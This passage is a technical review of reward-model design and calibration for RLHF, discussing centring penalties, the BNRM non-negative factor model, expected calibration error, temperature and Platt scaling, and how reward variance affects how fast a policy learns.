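Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included a centring penalty among their baselines. Yang and colleagues came closest with a variant of the plain loss that added −log sigmoid(r_chosen), which pushes chosen scores above zero. This variant did not help with 40,000 pairs and helped slightly with 400,000. But raising every score lowers the added term, so it creates an offset instead of removing one. Yang and colleagues' derivation of GRM assumes that the scores of chosen responses average zero, but the final loss does not enforce this.

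### Scores built from non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, blame dense hidden states that mix quality with length and formatting. Their Bayesian Non-Negative Reward Model (BNRM) describes each response by 1,024 factor activations θ_k and gives every factor a weight Φ_k that is the same for all responses:

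r = θ_1Φ_1 + θ_2Φ_2 + … + θ_1024Φ_1024 + ReLU(b)

The activations and weights cannot be negative, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With three factors, activations of (2, 0, 1), weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0) and a negative b, the score is 1. The third factor is active but has zero weight, so the model can detect a feature such as length without rewarding it.

The final score is therefore never negative either, whereas a centring penalty centres the scores of compared responses on zero. The two designs conflict because the sum of two non-negative scores is at least as large as the difference between them, so a pair sum of zero would force the margin to zero. At best, a pair-sum penalty on BNRM would push the rejected score to zero and then limit the margin. The lower bound of zero does not remove offsets, since b can still take any positive value.

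BNRM is Bayesian in that it treats activations and weights as uncertain. It learns a Weibull distribution, which covers positive numbers, for each one and samples from it during training. The spread of the activations represents ambiguity in people's preferences, and the spread of the weights represents uncertainty about which factors matter. Uncertainty about a margin raises the average Bradley-Terry loss. If a margin is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the average loss is 0.41, compared with 0.31 if the margin is always 1.

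The prior for every activation and weight is a gamma distribution that is densest near zero, and the loss penalises departures from it. Duan and colleagues intend this to keep most factors inactive. But the prior has a mean of 1, so the sum of 1,024 independent products of activation and weight would average 1,024, far from a centred score. The penalty's coefficient of 0.00001 is evidently too small to enforce that mean, since the weights they report for three of the most heavily weighted factors are only about 0.03. With a coefficient ten times smaller, RewardBench accuracy was 72.7%, about the same as the 72.5% at the default. The prior may therefore contribute less than the non-negative structure.

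BNRM's 72.5% compares with 64.5% for the plain loss and 66.8% for GRM, all using Gemma 2B and 40,000 training pairs. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Adding GRM's text loss to BNRM slightly lowered RewardBench accuracy on Gemma 2B and slightly raised it on Gemma 2 2B. A serious weakness of these comparisons is that Duan and colleagues trained BNRM at five times the baselines' learning rate, which could account for part of the gain.

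### BNRM in best-of-n and PPO

For best-of-n, Duan and colleagues drew up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With Gemma 2 2B, the plain model's own score rose the most as n increased, but its selections had the lowest gold scores and BNRM's had the highest. The best-of-n results for NormBT, GRM and Zhang and colleagues' method also use the same gold model, which its developers trained on all of Unified-Feedback, so any bias in it affects all these results.

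The PPO evidence is weaker than it first appears. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter policies and report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points across eight benchmarks, but the averages they print for the starting models do not match the individual scores. The table gives averages recomputed from those scores.

| Policy | Before PPO | Five rival methods | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
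| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5% | 65.9% to 68.6% | 75.0% |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 62.1% | 62.0% to 63.9% | 62.3% |

The gains are then 7.5 and 0.2 points, and four of the five competing methods beat BNRM on the second policy. Two question-answering benchmarks, TriviaQA and RACE, account for 94% of the gain on the first policy. TriviaQA accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. PPO on general instructions is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so a change in how it formats its answers seems more plausible.

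Judgements of whole responses are more encouraging. GPT-4.1 preferred the first policy on 50% of Arena-Hard prompts and its starting model on 22%, with ties on the rest. Two human experts, judging 50 pairs, preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the starting model 31%. These results show that PPO against BNRM improved the policy, but because both comparisons were with the starting model, they do not show that a plain reward model would have done worse.

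Duan and colleagues did not compare BNRM with a centring penalty. Their results also do not rule out the hidden-state-norm account, because doubling every activation still doubles the part of the score that depends on the response. A sharper test would be to train signed and non-negative factors at the same learning rate, with equally dispersed activation norms. If the non-negative version still depended less on length, that would support their diagnosis.

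## Calibration against ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. A reward model that gives the preferred response a 51% chance on every pair has the same ranking accuracy as one that gives it 99.9%. Anyone who uses the sigmoid of the margin as a probability, for example to send close comparisons to a human judge, also needs the margin's size to be calibrated. In a calibrated model, people choose the favoured response on about 80% of the pairs for which the model predicts 80%.

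### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by size, finds the gap between prediction and outcome in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

Take 100 pairs, and let the prediction be the probability that the model gives to whichever response it scores higher.

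| Prediction | Pairs | Average prediction | Labellers agreed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 40 | 60% | 26 (65%) | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 (70%) | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 30 | 95% | 24 (80%) | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 9.5 percentage points, and ranking accuracy is 71%. The model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two, but these errors do not cancel in the ECE.

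The ECE calculation is wrong if the prediction is always the probability of the chosen response. Labellers picked that response every time, so the observed frequency is 100% in every bin, and a well-calibrated prediction of 60% appears to be off by 40 points. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by entering every pair twice, once in each order and with opposite labels. With symmetrical bins, this gives the same ECE as the method in the table.

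A reward model can have a low ECE and still be useless. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a predictor that always returns the dataset average has an ECE of zero. A reward model does this on *RewardUQ*'s doubled dataset if it gives every response the same score. It then predicts 50% for every pair, which is exactly the average outcome, but it cannot rank anything. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, does distinguish this model from a useful one. Lower is better, and the constant model gets 0.25 while the model in the table gets about 0.21.

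### Average, probability and order

Suppose that 75% of people prefer response A to response B. Four reward models could score the pair like this:

| Scores of A and B | Average score | Predicted preference for A | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, −0.55 | 0 | 75% | right |
| 100.55, 99.45 | 100 | 75% | right |
| 5, −5 | 0 | 99.995% | right |
| −0.55, 0.55 | 0 | 25% | wrong |

A reward model whose scores average zero can still give miscalibrated probabilities or rank responses in the wrong order. Even a model that is calibrated over many pairs can rank responses wrongly. Suppose people prefer the first response 90% of the time on half the prompts and 40% of the time on the other half. A model that predicts 65% for every prompt is perfectly calibrated by ECE, but it ranks the less popular response higher on half the prompts. It agrees with 65% of individual judgements, while a model that always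 chose the more popular response would agree with 75%.

Adding a constant to every score changes their average but not the probabilities or the order. Dividing every score by the same positive number T, called the temperature, changes the probabilities but keeps the order. In temperature scaling, a developer picks the T that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs held out from training. If we replace each prediction for the 100 pairs above with its bin's average, the best T is about 1.87. The three predictions become 55%, 68% and 83%, and ECE falls to 5.4% while ranking accuracy stays at 71%. But the gap for the group with predictions closest to 50% grows from 5 points to nearly 10, because a single temperature moves all predictions towards 50% or all of them away from it.

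Best-of-n picks the same responses at any temperature, while in reinforcement learning a higher temperature acts like a stronger KL penalty.

A penalty during training can change the order of the scores as well as the probabilities, because the scores share the network's weights, and adjusting the temperature cannot restore the original order. In the BaseReward experiments, accuracy generally fell as the pair-sum penalty grew. BSR raised accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs but lowered it on easy ones.

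A single score is not a probability, even when the margins between scores are perfectly calibrated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that uses such as routing and safety gating therefore need an additional calibration layer. Centring does not provide one, because measuring how often a response that scores zero is acceptable requires labels on individual responses.

### A pair on which 75% of people agree

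If the training data reflect the 75% split, the average Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a margin of log 3, or about 1.10. A squared penalty λ(r_chosen² + r_rejected²) adds λd to the slope of the loss, so the minimum moves to the point where

0.75 − sigmoid(d) = λd

With λ = 0.1, the solution is d ≈ 0.74, which gives a predicted preference of 68%. The model still ranks the pair correctly but is underconfident by about 7 percentage points. The table repeats the calculation for pairs with weaker and stronger agreement. Its last column applies a temperature of 0.67, which restores the prediction for the 75% pair exactly.

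| People who agree | Calibrated margin | Margin at λ = 0.1 | Prediction | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 57% | 61% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.74 | 68% | 75% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.43 | 81% | 89% |

The penalty shrinks the smallest margin by about 30% and the largest by half, so a single temperature cannot correct all three margins. At λ = 0.01, little correction is needed, since the predictions are 59.6%, 74.0% and 92.5%.

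This assumes that the training data reflect the true split. If the dataset holds only one judgement of the pair, in favour of the majority's choice, and the network can fit that pair in isolation, the same penalty of 0.1 gives a prediction of 84%. The model is still overconfident, though far less so than without the penalty. Matching the true split would require λ = 0.23 for this pair, but 0.017 for a pair on which 95% agree. A squared penalty can therefore leave a model overconfident on some pairs and underconfident on others, and a developer has to measure calibration to find out which error dominates.

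The pair-sum penalty and BSR would leave this margin at log 3 and could affect calibration only through shared weights.

### Measurements on centred models

BSR models appear to have no published calibration measurements. Lin and colleagues found a 4% reduction in average margin, which would lower a typical prediction by only about 1 percentage point. This could make a slightly overconfident model a little less overconfident.

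*RewardUQ* evaluated models trained with the pair-sum penalty. One of its designs attaches several small scoring networks to a frozen language model, and another trains several sets of adapter weights inside the language model. Both use the average of the scores as the reward and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. This gives a range of plausible probabilities that the first response is preferred. The lower limit is calculated by subtracting one or more standard deviations from the first response's score and adding them to the second's, and the upper limit by doing the reverse.

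Offsets don't change the average prediction, but they can make the range far too wide. Suppose two members both score A 1.1 higher than B, with offsets of +5 and −5. The averaged scores are 0.55 and −0.55, which give the correct 75% probability that A is preferred. But each response's scores have a standard deviation of 7.1, so the range at one standard deviation runs from almost 0% to almost 100%. After centring, the standard deviation is zero and both limits are 75%. *RewardUQ* therefore describes the penalty as a crucial practical step that developers often overlook.

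However, its calibration results provide little evidence that the centring penalty helps. On RewardBench, with language models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, ECE was below 10% for all four designs tested, including two without the penalty. The researchers also selected settings partly for low ECE, with a limit of 5% on validation data. They report no comparison of the same ensemble with and without the penalty.

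The error measure for the range would not reveal the harm from offsets. It counts only how far the observed frequency falls outside the predicted limits, so a range from 0% to 100% has no error. The harm would appear in the share of pairs on which the model is confident, because *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident only if the two responses' score ranges do not overlap.

### Calibration of other recent reward models

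Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, examined the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to find the best of four responses. The Bradley-Terry model extends naturally to this task:

P(response i is best) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4))

Thies and colleagues pooled the probabilities for all four positions, sorted them into ten bins of equal width and computed the expected calibration error (ECE). They left out the benchmark's "Ties" category, in which several answers can be correct. Models with low ECE also tended to be accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. They suggest that quality varies more gradually in the first two categories, while one small slip can make a mathematical answer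 wrong.

The formula in their appendix omits the exponentials and divides each raw score by the sum of the four, which would make calibration depend on the offset. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would give probabilities of 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%, and if the four scores summed to zero, the probabilities would be undefined. Their main text describes the correct model, so the appendix formula is probably a mistake in the write-up.

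Pooling four positions also makes errors look smaller than in a pairwise test. Suppose a model always gives its favourite an 80% chance, divides the rest equally, and is right 70% of the time. The favourite's probability is 10 points too high and the other three are each 3.3 points too low, so the pooled ECE is 5%, compared with 10% for the favourite alone. Thies and colleagues prove that calibrated pairwise probabilities do not, in general, imply calibrated probabilities of being best, or vice versa.

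*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9, taken from the language model's probabilities for those digits. Training this ordinal model (OPRM) maximises the chance that a rating drawn for the chosen response is higher than one drawn for the rejected response. A second version also uses labels of "bad", "normal" or "good" to move the ratings towards 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively.

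| Model, 32 billion parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| OPRM | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| OPRM with quality labels | 90.9% | 5.2% |

This ECE measures calibration on the three quality levels, not on pairwise probabilities. The accuracy figures apparently do not measure ranking, because the paper's main results give different figures for RewardBench, 91.3% for OPRM and 88.9% with quality labels. The labels therefore made the ratings reflect absolute quality more accurately but made ranking slightly worse. The baseline appears to be the language model before reward training, so the table does not compare OPRM with a Bradley-Terry model.

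A model with bounded ratings can still be overconfident. If it puts all its probability on 9 for one response and on 1 for the other, it predicts the preference with certainty, which minimises OPRM's loss.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on 186,000 responses from real conversations, each sorted into one of four satisfaction levels based on the user's next message. The scores run from 1 to 4, so the margins are small. On RM-Bench's normal pairs, the model was right 87% of the time when the margin exceeded 0.2, as it did for about half of all pairs. The sigmoid of 0.2 is only 55%, so probabilities computed from the raw margins would be far too low.

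Peng and colleagues therefore fitted two numbers, a and b:

confidence = sigmoid(a × margin + b)

This method is called Platt scaling. The parameter a is an inverse temperature, a = 1/T. A nonzero b breaks the Bradley-Terry rule that equal scores mean a 50% preference probability. They fitted a and b on half of the pairs and measured an ECE of 2.8% on the other half, compared with 8.8% for ArmoRM. They do not state whether they also fitted a and b for ArmoRM. If they did not, most of the difference may come from the fitting.

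The WildReward paper also tested whether scores are comparable across prompts, which is where offsets do harm. On 948 responses from held-out conversations, WildReward separated satisfied from dissatisfied users much better than Bradley-Terry reward models did. The test data came from the same source and labelling process as WildReward's training data, which gave it an advantage. Testing a centred Bradley-Terry model in the same way would be informative.

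### Why accurate models look better calibrated

The ECE figures for OPRM and WildReward describe different events, so 2.8% is not simply better than 5.2%. Comparisons within one test can mislead as well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the simplest case. If a model has the same confidence q in every answer and is right with frequency a, then

ECE = |a − q|

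Two models that are always 90% confident, with accuracies of 70% and 80%, have ECEs of 20% and 10%. The second looks twice as well calibrated, although both express the same confidence.

OPRM's results may be an example. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence was 69.6 + 26.7 = 96.3% for the baseline and 90.9 + 5.2 = 96.1% for the final model. Higher accuracy would then explain almost all of the fall in ECE, and training would have barely reduced confidence. The OPRM paper instead credits its training method with preventing overconfidence.

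Yang and colleagues propose three ways to control for accuracy:

- compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong;
- reweight one model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's;
- have both models judge the same set of candidate answers.

The second method would lower the final OPRM model's accuracy to the baseline's by giving each right answer a weight of 0.77 and each wrong answer a weight of 3.35. If the model had been 96% confident on every answer, this reweighting would raise its ECE from 5% to about 26%, close to the baseline's.

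They applied these controls to language models' confidence in their own answers. The controls often changed which model appeared better calibrated. This happened in up to 53% of comparisons between small and large models, depending on the method and measure, and in up to 65% of comparisons between models with and without extended reasoning. They did not test reward models, but the same arithmetic applies.

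ECE with these controls has a narrower use than the original ECE. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but reweighting its results to an accuracy of 70% gives it an ECE of 20%. Anyone relying on the model's probabilities should therefore look at the original ECE on representative data. The controlled version is for judging whether one training method produces more sensible confidence than another. A good test of a centring penalty would be to train the same network on the same pairs with and without the penalty, fit a temperature to each version, and report ECE alongside ranking accuracy.

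### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Small margins also affect how fast a policy learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a policy can learn very slowly even from a reward model that ranks every response correctly. Learning speed depends on reward variance as well as accuracy. Reward variance is how much the scores vary among the responses that the policy writes to a prompt.

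A policy with two possible responses shows why. Let it write the better one with probability p, and let d be the margin between them. If training adjusts the log-odds of the better response, then

slope of the average score = p(1 − p)d

reward variance = p(1 − p)d²

At p = 0.5, cutting the margin from 1 to 0.1 reduces the slope from 0.25 to 0.025, so each training step achieves a tenth as much even though the order is unchanged. The slope is also small when p is close to 0, so a large margin helps little if the policy almost never writes the better response. Adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the margin or the slope, so moving the zero point does not slow learning in this way.

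The general theorem covers language models that write one token at a time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The theorem's minimum training time applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. Low score variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the gradient cannot grow quickly during training. Halving every score cuts the variance to a quarter and raises the minimum time by a factor of about 1.6. The actual slowdown may be greater, because the theorem gives only a lower limit. The theorem also assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

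A second theorem compares two extreme reward models for a simplified policy that has a separate parameter for each response. The first ranks everything correctly but gives almost equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write, so learning can take arbitrarily long. The second ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good response a much higher score than the rest, so the policy soon learns to write it. The first model would be ideal for best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

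In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold model and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with RLOO. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and UltraFeedback responses. They also trained policies on the gold scores and on a compressed version that kept the responses in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. The table shows five of these seven cases.

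| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold scores raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, one trained reward model worked better than the gold scores themselves. After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

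These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which combines perfect accuracy with very low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy should not be taken as a general rule. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on. With the trained reward models, the gold score levelled off sooner and could fall. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gold score did not rise as much.

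This is in tension with calibration. If people would split 55 to 45 between two responses, the calibrated margin is 0.2, and a policy that writes both equally often gets a reward variance of only 0.01. A developer can resolve much of this tension by using the calibrated scores wherever the probabilities matter and multiplying them by a constant for reinforcement learning. GRPO does something similar within each group when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

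However, multiplying by a constant cannot undo uneven compression. Razin and colleagues had already put all their rewards on a common scale, so the slow learning in their experiment came from how the compressed scores were distributed. A squared penalty also compresses unevenly. In the example with λ = 0.1, it reduces the margin of the 95% pair from 7.3 to 5.0 times the margin of the 60% pair.
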